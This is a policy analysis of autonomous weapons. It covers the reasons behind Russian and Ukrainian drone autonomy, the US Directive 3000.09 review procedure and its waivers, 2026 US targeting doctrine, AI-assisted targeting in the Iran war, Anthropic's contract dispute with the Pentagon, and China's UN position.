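The known dates do not clearly show that autonomy spread by imitation, with one side loosening its rules after seeing the other's weapons. Ukraine's reported test near Chasiv Yar took place around mid-2024, and the V2U appeared in public that September, probably too soon for Russian engineers to have designed it in response. Ukraine kept its ban after the V2U entered service. Officials later indicated, at the press conference where Kokhanovskyy spoke, that the government was discussing with defence companies how to loosen the ban. They may have had Russian drones in mind, but no published account of those talks gives that as the reason.

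It is hard to find a Russian rule that could have changed. According to CSIS, Russia is developing the V2U without the ethical or regulatory limits that Western states accept.

Jamming explains more of these design changes. CSIS interprets the Molniya's homing as a pragmatic response to electronic warfare rather than a step towards full autonomy. Removing the V2U's modem also makes sense as a response to jamming, because it left nothing to jam. The need to save manpower favours autonomy too. A piloted strike occupies three to six people, whereas a crew that launches a free-searching drone can prepare the next one at once. Both pressures would exist even if the other side had kept a human in the loop for every strike.

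Jamming is still an action between rivals, but it fits badly among the counter-measures in the earlier model. It works best against piloted drones, so it gives the rival a reason to make its drones autonomous. A state that wants to hold out against autonomous drones without encouraging more of them would do better with nets, guns and interceptor drones, which stop both kinds.

Rivalry is more evident in command software. Russian military writers have called Delta, which Ukraine uses to combine sensor data and coordinate its drones, a clear Ukrainian advantage, and Russia is now building an equivalent called Svod. The most explicit appeal to a rival's example comes from outside the war, in CSIS's argument that Russia's drones are a reason for the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now.

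### Why control is harder in attack than in defence

The first difficulty is the drones' range. Phalanx can hit targets within about 1.5 km of its ship, while a drone with a range of 50 km could reach any point in an area more than a thousand times as large. Nobody can check all of that area before launch, and much of it may contain civilians.

The mix of objects in the area matters as much as its size, for the same reason that Patriot's settings went wrong in 2003. Suppose recognition software marks 90% of military vehicles as targets and wrongly marks 2% of civilian ones. Along a stretch of front with 50 military and 10 civilian vehicles, it would on average mark 45 military vehicles and 0.2 civilian ones, so fewer than one target in 200 would be civilian. In a town behind the lines with 5 military and 200 civilian vehicles, it would mark 4.5 military vehicles and 4 civilian ones, so nearly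 half its targets would be civilian. These numbers are invented, but they show why a success rate measured at the front is a poor guide to the results of a strike 80 km behind it.

Attack drones also fly longer than interceptors, which reach their targets within seconds. A drone flying 50 km at 60 km/h needs 50 minutes, and in that time a convoy can leave and a school bus can take its place. A pilot who sees this on the video can turn the drone away, but a commander cannot recall a V2U launched without a modem.

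The laws of war forbid attacks on soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The question of surrender hardly arises in missile defence, because the targets are missiles. Soldiers often surrender with a gesture that depends on the situation, and a drone trained to find vehicles is not trained to recognise raised hands. Mines cannot recognise surrender either. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), notes that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. Unlike a mine, which stays where soldiers laid it, a drone can follow someone who is trying to get away.

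In August 2026 the heads of the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines autonomously targeting humans (Louis, 2026, *UN, Red Cross heads warn autonomous weapons poised to cross*). If the accounts of Chasiv Yar or Velykyi Burluk are right, armies had already let machines do this. The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict (The Citizen, 2026, *World must rein in autonomous weapons*). A Harpy would probably fall outside both bans when its user knows which radars are in the area. The drone that struck the petrol station is harder to classify, because its software looked for tanks of gas rather than people.

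A human pilot does not guarantee a lawful attack, since pilots misjudge blurred images and some may attack civilians on purpose. Careful limits can make an autonomous attack fairly predictable, for example if the drone may strike only armoured vehicles, only in an area that civilians have left, and only for twenty minutes before it disarms itself. But these limits have to work without a link to an operator. A drone that has lost GPS estimates its position by matching the ground to stored pictures, and after snow or heavy shelling the ground may no longer match. If the drone then drifts out of its permitted area, it cannot detect the error and hold fire.

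## The US directive on autonomy in weapons

The United States has had written rules for autonomous drones since November 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. The directive is an internal order to the US military and is mainly procedural. It sets out what developers must build and test, and which officials must approve a weapon before troops receive it.

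### Scope and general duties

The directive covers the Department of Defense's design, purchase, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they are lethal. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also does not apply to other agencies. Human Rights Watch, a non-governmental organisation that co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, points out that these include the CIA, which has played an active part in drone strikes.

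Developers must design every covered weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means people must be involved in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually.

The testing rules are more concrete. Testers must try the hardware and software in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or else break off or obtain further input from an operator. Scharre, who led the drafting group in 2012, concludes in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), his commentary on the new text, that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". This is the closest the directive comes to a prohibition, but it sets no numerical limits,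 so a commander could intend a search of one valley for twenty minutes or of a whole province for two days.

### The senior review and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Formal development starts only after a preliminary design review or an equivalent milestone, so engineers can do early research without this approval. Fielding means operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

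Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and that defend a staffed base, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations;
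- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

The second group covers weapons such as Patriot, Phalanx and Aegis. In the second and third groups, the weapon may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. But vehicles and aircraft count as equipment even when people are inside them, as the crew of the Tornado were in 2003.

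The 2023 revision widened the defensive exemptions. Scharre explains that a supervised weapon previously had to be in the same place as the people it protected, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. It can now be elsewhere on a network. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new, and Scharre notes that it does not require attacks to be fast or numerous. A supervised gun guarding a robot boat could therefore fire automatically at an approaching vessel without senior review, even if its operator had time to decide.

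### One drone through the procedure

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that flies 60 km behind the front, circles without a radio link, and dives at air-defence vehicles that its camera recognises.

The Army would first have to classify the drone. If its orders are to attack any launcher of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a type of target is not a specific target group. The developer might argue for the easier category, semi-autonomous, which the Department of Defense also applies to some munitions that lock on after launch. Crews must use those munitions in a way that maximizes the chance that the seeker will find only targets an operator has selected.

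Whether that argument works depends on how old the sighting is. Suppose an operator selects a launcher that can drive at 40 km/h. Five minutes later it could be anywhere within 3.3 km, an area of about 35 km². The drone has a good chance of finding that launcher and no other. After thirty minutes the radius is 20 km and the area about 1,260 km², which might contain several launchers that nobody selected. The directive does not specify how large the search area can become before the operator no longer counts as having selected the target.

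If the Army accepts that the drone is autonomous, no exemption applies, because nobody supervises it and it is not defending anything. Before formal development, the three officials must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. The limits of time and area are harder to meet without a radio link, because the drone cannot receive more input from an operator and has to end an engagement by itself. Engineers could make it disarm after forty minutes, or as soon as it can no longer determine whether it is inside its permitted area.

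A less prominent paragraph of the directive incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and it may be a bigger obstacle for the drone than the word "appropriate". One principle requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways, but nobody can switch off a drone that has no receiver. The officials would have to accept software that detects its own errors, or insist on a receiver that might work when the jamming is weak.

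Before the Army fields the drone, the officials look for results instead of plans. The Army would need test data, trained crews, controls that those crews understand, a completed legal review and a way to monitor changes in operating conditions. It would also have to show that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Suppose that a year later the Army wants the same drone to attack fuel trucks. The drone needs a new review if the change in targets is substantial enough to fall outside the original approval. The same applies to changes in its algorithms, missions, surroundings or expected countermeasures. Scharre considers this requirement one of the most consequential additions to the directive in 2023. It addresses the problem that a software update can turn one weapon into another, although officials still have to judge which changes are substantial.

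The Army could also avoid the senior review altogether. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it. The waiver covers both rounds of approval and their checklists, so the three officials would no longer have to agree that the evidence was good enough. The duties to allow human judgment, test the weapon and review its legality would still apply, because they appear elsewhere in the directive.

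### What a rival's deployment could change

The procedure does not rule out this drone, or even one that targets people. Michael Horowitz, whose office led the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to the news site Breaking Defense (2023).

If a rival were already destroying American launchers with such drones, the Pentagon could loosen its practice without changing the directive. The deputy secretary could treat the losses as an urgent military need and grant a waiver. Officials could also decide that approving a search area was now an "appropriate" level of judgment, because that level depends partly on the operational context, which includes a rival's weapons.

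The directive's glossary gives officials further discretion. It says that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never attacking. If a rival's drones made the mission harder, officials might accept more unintended attacks. They would still need test results, but they would decide how good those results had to be.

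The Congressional Research Service reports that US officials have openly said competitors might force their hand, but it does not name the officials. Robert Work fits the description. He conceded in 2016 that a less cautious competitor might make the United States reconsider its limits on delegation. As deputy secretary of defense, he could waive the review himself.

General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sounded more restrictive at a Senate hearing in July 2017, when he said he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of deciding whether to take a human life. His position is compatible with Work's, since Work was speaking about what a rival might force on the United States and Selva about what he thought right. Neither man's statement bound his successors. In 2026 Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, took a view closer to Work's. He told NOTUS that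 any discussion of the policy had to include what adversaries were doing, because the United States would need to respond to their new capabilities.

### The 2023 wording and its critics

Observers disagreed about how much the 2023 revision changed. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change", and Lawfare found it close in substance to the original but clearer about which weapons need extra scrutiny. In *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Klare (2023) said it seemed designed to help bring autonomous weapons into service. The changes in wording support both views.

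| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as expected | To provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
| Lost radio link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not select new targets | No separate rule, but any weapon with an autonomous mode needs senior review unless another exemption applies |
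| Supervised defence without senior review | Staffed bases and crewed platforms | Also networked defence and uncrewed vehicles |
| Waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception, though a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews |

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic criticised several of these changes in a joint analysis. A Pentagon official, whom the analysis does not name, had answered some of the points at a January 2023 briefing for civil society groups.

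Some criticisms are weak. The new text replaces "shall" with "will", which Human Rights Watch says turns an obligation into a prediction. The official replied that the change was unintentional and followed the Pentagon's style guide, and the guide does have a rule against "shall". Human Rights Watch also objected that the revision narrowed "unintended engagement" to attacks on the wrong target, excluding other unintended harm. The official said the aim was to broaden the term, and the Department of Defense's full definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, so the fear seems exaggerated.

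Human Rights Watch regretted that the Pentagon had deleted the word "control" in several places, because the word covers both the judgment and the physical act needed to keep a weapon in check. The official answered that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. But the dispute is partly about hijacking, since the deleted phrase that Human Rights Watch quotes concerned "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 text still requires protection against unauthorised interference, so little has changed in practice. The deletion is nevertheless consistent with repeated US objections to the word at UN talks.

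Human Rights Watch has a stronger case against the phrase "sufficient confidence", which Scharre also calls a softer requirement. The new wording may be more honest, since no test can guarantee that a weapon will work, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough. Human Rights Watch is also right that the directive does not explain what level of judgment is appropriate or who determines it.

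It is unclear whether the senior review is strict, because the Pentagon has not published any of its decisions. Nobody outside the government knows of a weapon that has passed or failed it. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon, asked again after the directive was revised, refused to discuss particular weapons. The 2023 version of the directive requires programme officials to record why a weapon needs no review. Scharre compares this to a box that they must tick and thinks it will help prevent weapons from being missed, but the records are internal.

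According to Just Security, the natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons. It found no reports of any in use, though the Pentagon has never said outright that there are none. It adds that some projects could eventually produce such weapons, such as Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

The main disagreement is about whether any weapon should be banned outright. Human Rights Watch wants to ban weapons that attack without meaningful human control and those that target people. The directive lets officials decide case by case whether to approve either kind. If a rival fielded such weapons, a US government bound by a ban would have to repeal or break it to match them. Under the directive, it could approve a matching weapon without violating its own policy.

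### The order to revise the directive

President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive, and required a review every year after that. CSIS notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Previously, the Pentagon's general rules allowed a directive to stand for up to ten years. With yearly reviews, the Pentagon can revise the text much sooner in response to a rival's latest weapons.

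The memorandum relies partly on the argument from rivals. Its opening section claims that competitors have deployed autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" while earlier US administrations slowed adoption with bureaucracy. The updated directive must be consistent with a policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but that policy also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The order could therefore lead to looser reviews, stricter technical standards or both.

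No revised directive, or news report describing one, had come to light by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the date or issued the update without publicity, so the 2023 version is the latest whose contents are publicly known. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has moved ahead with a new command for drones and robotic weapons, which is due to begin initial operations by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

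The order worried some members of Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter what considerations were going into the update. He told NOTUS that removing humans from decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz was less concerned about the revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could usefully write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

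### What Congress requires and may add

Congress has so far focused on finding out what the Pentagon does. The Congressional Research Service lists three reporting requirements, each from an annual defence act. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. The 2025 act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act adds a requirement to give notice of any waiver.

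These rules would require officials to report a new text or a waiver, but not a change in their own view of what is "appropriate". The committees might learn of such a change only from the next yearly report, and only if the change led to the approval or deployment of a weapon.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would go further. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee finished the draft on 10 June. The bill would write the existing review process into law, create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it is not hostile to these weapons. The bill would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office,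 whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The text draws on proposals from several Democrats. The defense bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it in June.

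NOTUS writes that the bill does not spell out what human judgment would look like, but the Arms Control Association describes fairly specific requirements. By its account, operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe, and the weapon must give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected its targets.

Read strictly, these requirements would exclude the Army's imagined drone, because nobody can supervise or take over a weapon without a radio link. The Pentagon could argue that a timer is a way to end an attack and that the crew supervises the drone by setting its limits before launch. If the strict reading prevailed, the United States would need an exception from Congress to lawfully field its own version of the V2U. Under the 2023 directive, it needs only the senior review or a waiver.

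## US doctrine in 2026 and the argument from rivals

The directive on autonomy governs which weapons American forces may develop and field. A separate document, the joint targeting doctrine, covers how commanders choose what to strike. The Pentagon approved a new version of the doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, and Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported on its contents on 25 June. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, quotes the doctrine's central phrase, which refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

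### What the targeting doctrine foresees and what it permits

Amoussou (2026) writes in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* that a human operator initiates each action under current rules, relaying Bloomberg's report for a newspaper in Benin. Under the new text, AI could start some stages of the targeting process while an official supervises.

"Actions" could mean much less than attacks. Suppose software detects a missile launcher leaving a shed. It could send a reconnaissance drone for a closer look, find an aircraft within range and propose a strike to an officer, who would still decide whether to attack. Or it could order the attack and give the officer a minute to stop it. The phrase covers both arrangements, and only the second puts the human on the loop for the attack itself. Wondrasek takes the phrase to end the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger,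 but those few words don't establish that.

The doctrine also reportedly warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' successes in AI may require the armed forces to start using fully autonomous systems. Amoussou leaves this warning out, but it appears in Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), an article in a Russian tabloid, and Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), from the Chinese service of Russia's state news agency. Both outlets have reasons to make the Pentagon look eager to hand killing to machines, and translation may have changed the exact wording. But both summarise a Bloomberg article that anyone can check, so the gist is probably right.

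If it is, the doctrine mentions two steps, human monitoring and full autonomy, but doesn't authorise either for any particular weapon. The phrase "may require" is a forecast, and a drone that attacks without approval would still need a senior review or a waiver under the directive. A defence official told Bloomberg that the AI tools now in use do not select or strike targets by themselves.

Forecasts in doctrine still have practical effects, because staff officers train by the doctrine and contractors design software to fit it. Amoussou expects the changes to guide how the forces gradually bring AI into their procedures. If a rival's weapons later made AI-initiated strikes seem urgent, the procedures for such strikes might already exist. Wondrasek quotes the doctrine's warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" but adds that the doctrine offers no ethical guidelines.

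Meanwhile, senior officials keep insisting that people make the lethal decisions. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March post in which Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to a CNN report carried by the television station KTVZ. Vice President J.D. Vance told Air Force Academy graduates that military personnel must keep the final say on targets, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*.

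These statements do not contradict the doctrine, because Hegseth was describing the present and the doctrine concerns the future. Cooper's "always" does cover the future, but an admiral's social media post does not bind his successors. The statements also allow for extensive use of AI in choosing targets. According to CNN, the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI. If an officer picks 300 targets from a list of 5,000 that software compiled, the officer has made the decisions in Hegseth's sense, even if nobody examined how the software produced the list.

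### Monitoring at the pace of the Iran war

The war against Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, suggests how many such decisions a staff may face. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage. In late 2024 the system gained Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. Commanders can now use the two together to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations. Manson said in an interview with GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards.

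US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran operations and more than 2,000 within a week, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Vision of Humanity, citing Central Command, reports that the total had passed 13,000 by 9 April. That is about 340 targets a day over roughly 38 days of strikes. The total includes any targets that people chose without help from AI.

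The time someone could have spent on each target depends on how many people were reviewing them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recount that an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. If 20 officers did nothing but review targets for twelve hours a day, with one officer per target, together they would have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes a day.

| Targets a day | Time per target with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 30 minutes each |
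|---|---|---|
| 340 (average of the war) | 42 minutes | 15 |
| 1,000 (opening day) | 14 minutes | 42 |
| 5,000 (Maven's reported capacity) | 3 minutes | 209 |

Forty-two minutes is long enough to look at images, read a file and ask a colleague, so the war's average pace doesn't prove that officers approved targets without thinking. Planners had probably listed many of the fixed targets struck on the opening day well before the war. Mobile launchers are harder to review because they may drive off before the review ends. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment remained central to targeting, but outsiders can't check this without knowing how many people reviewed the targets. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that several militaries already used AI in targeting and that the scale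 and pace of the operations in Iran appear to be the new element.

The move from approval to monitoring matters most when reviewers fall behind. If 20 officers each work 12 hours and spend half an hour on each target, they can check 480 of the opening day's 1,000 targets. If every strike needs approval, the other 520 strikes wait. If AI initiates the strikes and the officers only monitor, those 520 go ahead unless somebody intervenes.

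At that scale, the officers can check only a sample of the proposals, though this can still be useful. If 2% of the proposals were wrong, the officers would find about ten errors among the 480 they checked and might halt the system. But there would probably be about ten more errors among the 520 they had not checked, and some of those mistaken strikes might already have taken place.

Manson told GZERO that the ability to cross-check was quietly eroding as the process sped up. *Testing the Limits* (2026), on the international law website Opinio Juris, adds that AI outputs can look authoritative enough to encourage people to defer to them. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The process may get even faster.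 *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a new tool intended to speed it up.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a minimum of five seconds for each decision in autonomous attacks, which operational commanders could waive. At that pace, one person could approve 8,640 targets in a twelve-hour shift, so a minimum would help only if it were much longer. Small Wars Journal suggests testing instead whether a person can make a meaningful legal assessment in the time available, and warns that someone who must veto a machine within seconds becomes "a mere procedural cog".

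Other proposals try to improve the review itself. Wondrasek summarises three from Eli Talbert. The analyst who finds a target should not be the commander who authorises the attack, the software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, and the analyst should write a sentence explaining the choice. All three are sensible protections against automation bias, but they take time. A government that believes its rival has no such steps will be tempted to drop these first.

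The directive on autonomy does little about any of this, because it does not cover programs that only propose targets. The House Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called that a "big change".

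### The strike on the school in Minab

Early in the war a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than a hundred children. Several news organisations reported that the missile was American. In March the Pentagon said it was still investigating, according to an MIT Technology Review article that the blog Infotechzy (2026) reposted. The article also cites a New York Times report that a preliminary investigation had found a problem with outdated targeting data, and says there was "no evidence yet" to explain what role, if any, generative AI had played.

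American forces used Maven and Claude elsewhere in the campaign, but this does not show that either program put the school on a list. Either software or officers might have drawn the target from an old database. AI may also have had no part in choosing the school but contributed to a pace that left less time for checking. The preliminary finding is compatible with all three possibilities.

Outdated data would be a problem for human reviewers too. If a file wrongly lists a building as military, an officer who checks the target only against that file will miss the error, whether the check takes 42 seconds or 42 minutes. The officer needs an independent, more recent source, such as a new satellite image that shows children in the yard. An approval rule protects people in such a building only if it requires this kind of check. But a machine that proposed the school from the same file would have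 made the mistake faster, and could have repeated it for every other outdated entry before anyone noticed.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command at a Marine Corps base in Virginia. Despite its name, it covers drones and robots generally, including drones flown by people. It is to have "service-like authorities" (powers that normally belong to an armed service) and to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment across the forces (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The army, navy and other services will each form their own component command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

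Hegseth put Owen West, the director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, in charge of Project Agincourt, the effort to prepare the command. At Agincourt in 1415, an outnumbered English army used longbows to beat armoured French knights, and Hegseth compared the longbow to cheap drones that can defeat expensive weapons.

West and Strasiser set out a timetable for the command in a memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained. They were to send guidance to the forces by 4 December, consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December and nominate a four-star commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires legislation, but West and Strasiser wrote that without it, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congress may therefore have less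 influence over the command than the need for a law suggests.

Neither of Vincent's articles gives a budget for the command, but the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, puts the Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomous weapons at $13.4 billion. The center says part of the pressure to keep up comes from the rapid progress of small drones in the war in Ukraine.

Hegseth also referred to Ukraine, but as a lesson in organisation. He said it showed that a military needs "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt", and he promised to combine procurement with operations. The approved mission includes "cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop a weapon than it costs to build. The published passages from Hegseth and the memo do not contain the argument that a rival has fielded fully autonomous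 weapons and that the United States must match them.

Those passages also do not change who approves an attack. The command could still weaken the rules by working fast. Under the directive, a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms requires a new senior review. If engineers near the front alter a drone's recognition software every week, someone must decide each time whether the change is substantial, and a command whose purpose is rapid adaptation will have a reason to decide that it is not.

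### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who may set limits on military AI. In early 2026 the company wanted its contract to exclude the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the model for any lawful purpose.

In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American troops and civilians. He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

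Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied in an interview that month that the military had to prepare for what China was doing and could not promise a company in writing that it would forgo a means of defending the country. He also argued that the public should trust the military to do the right thing, and pointed to existing laws and policies as protection. Michael is one of the officials who conduct the senior review under those policies.

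The two men disagreed less about rivals than their quarrel suggests, because both thought the United States might one day need fully autonomous weapons. Their dispute was over whether the technology was ready and who should judge that. Existing policy would not have given Anthropic what it wanted, since a contract that permits every lawful use would permit these weapons once officials approved them.

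Michael had a reasonable point that an elected government should not have to ask a supplier which weapons it may use, particularly during a war. But a supplier knows its product's faults, and refusing to sell it for a purpose it considers unsafe is different from deciding what the military may do with other products. Anthropic's limit would have left the Pentagon free to build autonomous drones with other software. Russia's V2U drone, for example, can search for targets with a free image-recognition program and no large language model. Accepting the limit would therefore probably have done little immediate harm to the military and provided little protection against autonomous weapons in general.

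The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI, as Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) recounts. The label allows the department to shut a company out of defence work. In March the Pentagon called for Anthropic's technology to be removed from military operations within six months, according to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*. An internal memo suggested that the technology was used in areas including nuclear weapons and missile defence. At the same time, American forces were relying on Anthropic's model Claude in the Iran campaign, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was too dangerous for the supply chain.

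Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation. But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation made under a different law. Both rulings were interim, so neither decided whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully.

The Pentagon has also said that buying AI from several companies would help it avoid depending on any one supplier and keep the armed forces flexible, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. A single company's refusal restricts the Pentagon less when it has other suppliers.

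### How much of the change rivals explain

Officials appeal to rivals most directly when they explain why the United States should adopt AI quickly. *Pentagon Reveals New AI ‘Acceleration’ Strategy* (Machi, 2026) presents the January strategy as part of an effort to stay ahead of peer adversaries. The reported sentence in the targeting doctrine gives adversaries' progress and the speed of war as the two reasons why full autonomy might become necessary. Both of these appeals, like Michael's remark about China, concern what a rival may do or how far its AI has advanced. None of the three identifies a deployed weapon that the United States has to counter.

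Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman went further, telling the Pentagon reporter Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were aiming to replace humans, while the US military was not. His example was a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. He may know of secret programmes, but he named no system, and a simple sensor could do what he described, so his example adds little to the evidence about these countries' rules.

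Jamming better explains the autonomy of the drones themselves. Amir Husain, co-author of a book on AI and war, told Fortune (2026) that some American drones must operate without human guidance when the enemy jams their signals. Some of these drones copy Iranian designs, which is a clear case of one state imitating another's weapon, but a state can copy a drone without adopting the same rules for its use.

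Cost and procurement matter most for the new command, as they do in the Pentagon's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a June memo that put one manager in charge of drone programmes and cites orders on procurement reform and one on "American Drone Dominance". Officials have long wanted faster purchasing, and would want cheap drones even if every rival kept a human in the loop. Rivalry makes these aims more urgent and easier to defend in Congress. The argument from rivals therefore needs some care, because an official who wants fewer reviews gains by describing rivals as unrestrained. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads NSPM-11 as also putting speed of adoption before cautious governance.

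The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the targeting doctrine came from several years' work and lessons from past operations. If that is right, planners began the revision before most of the events that now seem to justify it. The case then looks more like the US Navy's planning for unrestricted submarine warfare in early 1941 than Britain's response to chlorine attacks in 1915. The Navy's officers prepared to drop a limit before any enemy had broken it against them. The comparison is imperfect because the Navy had an order ready to send, whereas the doctrine reportedly contains a forecast. Still, a rival that reads the forecast may act before knowing whether it will come true.

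## China's stated position and its military programme

China has told the UN that it would support a ban on some autonomous weapons, while its armed forces work on much of the technology that such weapons need. The two policies are compatible because the ban China proposes would cover very few weapons.

### The five features

Chinese diplomats listed five features of an unacceptable weapon in 2018 and repeated them in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). Such a weapon is lethal, carrying enough explosive or other means to kill. It is autonomous, and no human intervenes or controls it during the entire task. Nobody can stop it once it has started. It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". It also evolves, learning from its surroundings until its abilities exceed what people expected.

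The paper suggests a treaty banning weapons with "all of the five characteristics". It accepts weapons with any degree of autonomy if they comply with the laws of war and always stay under human control, so that people can suspend them "at any time".

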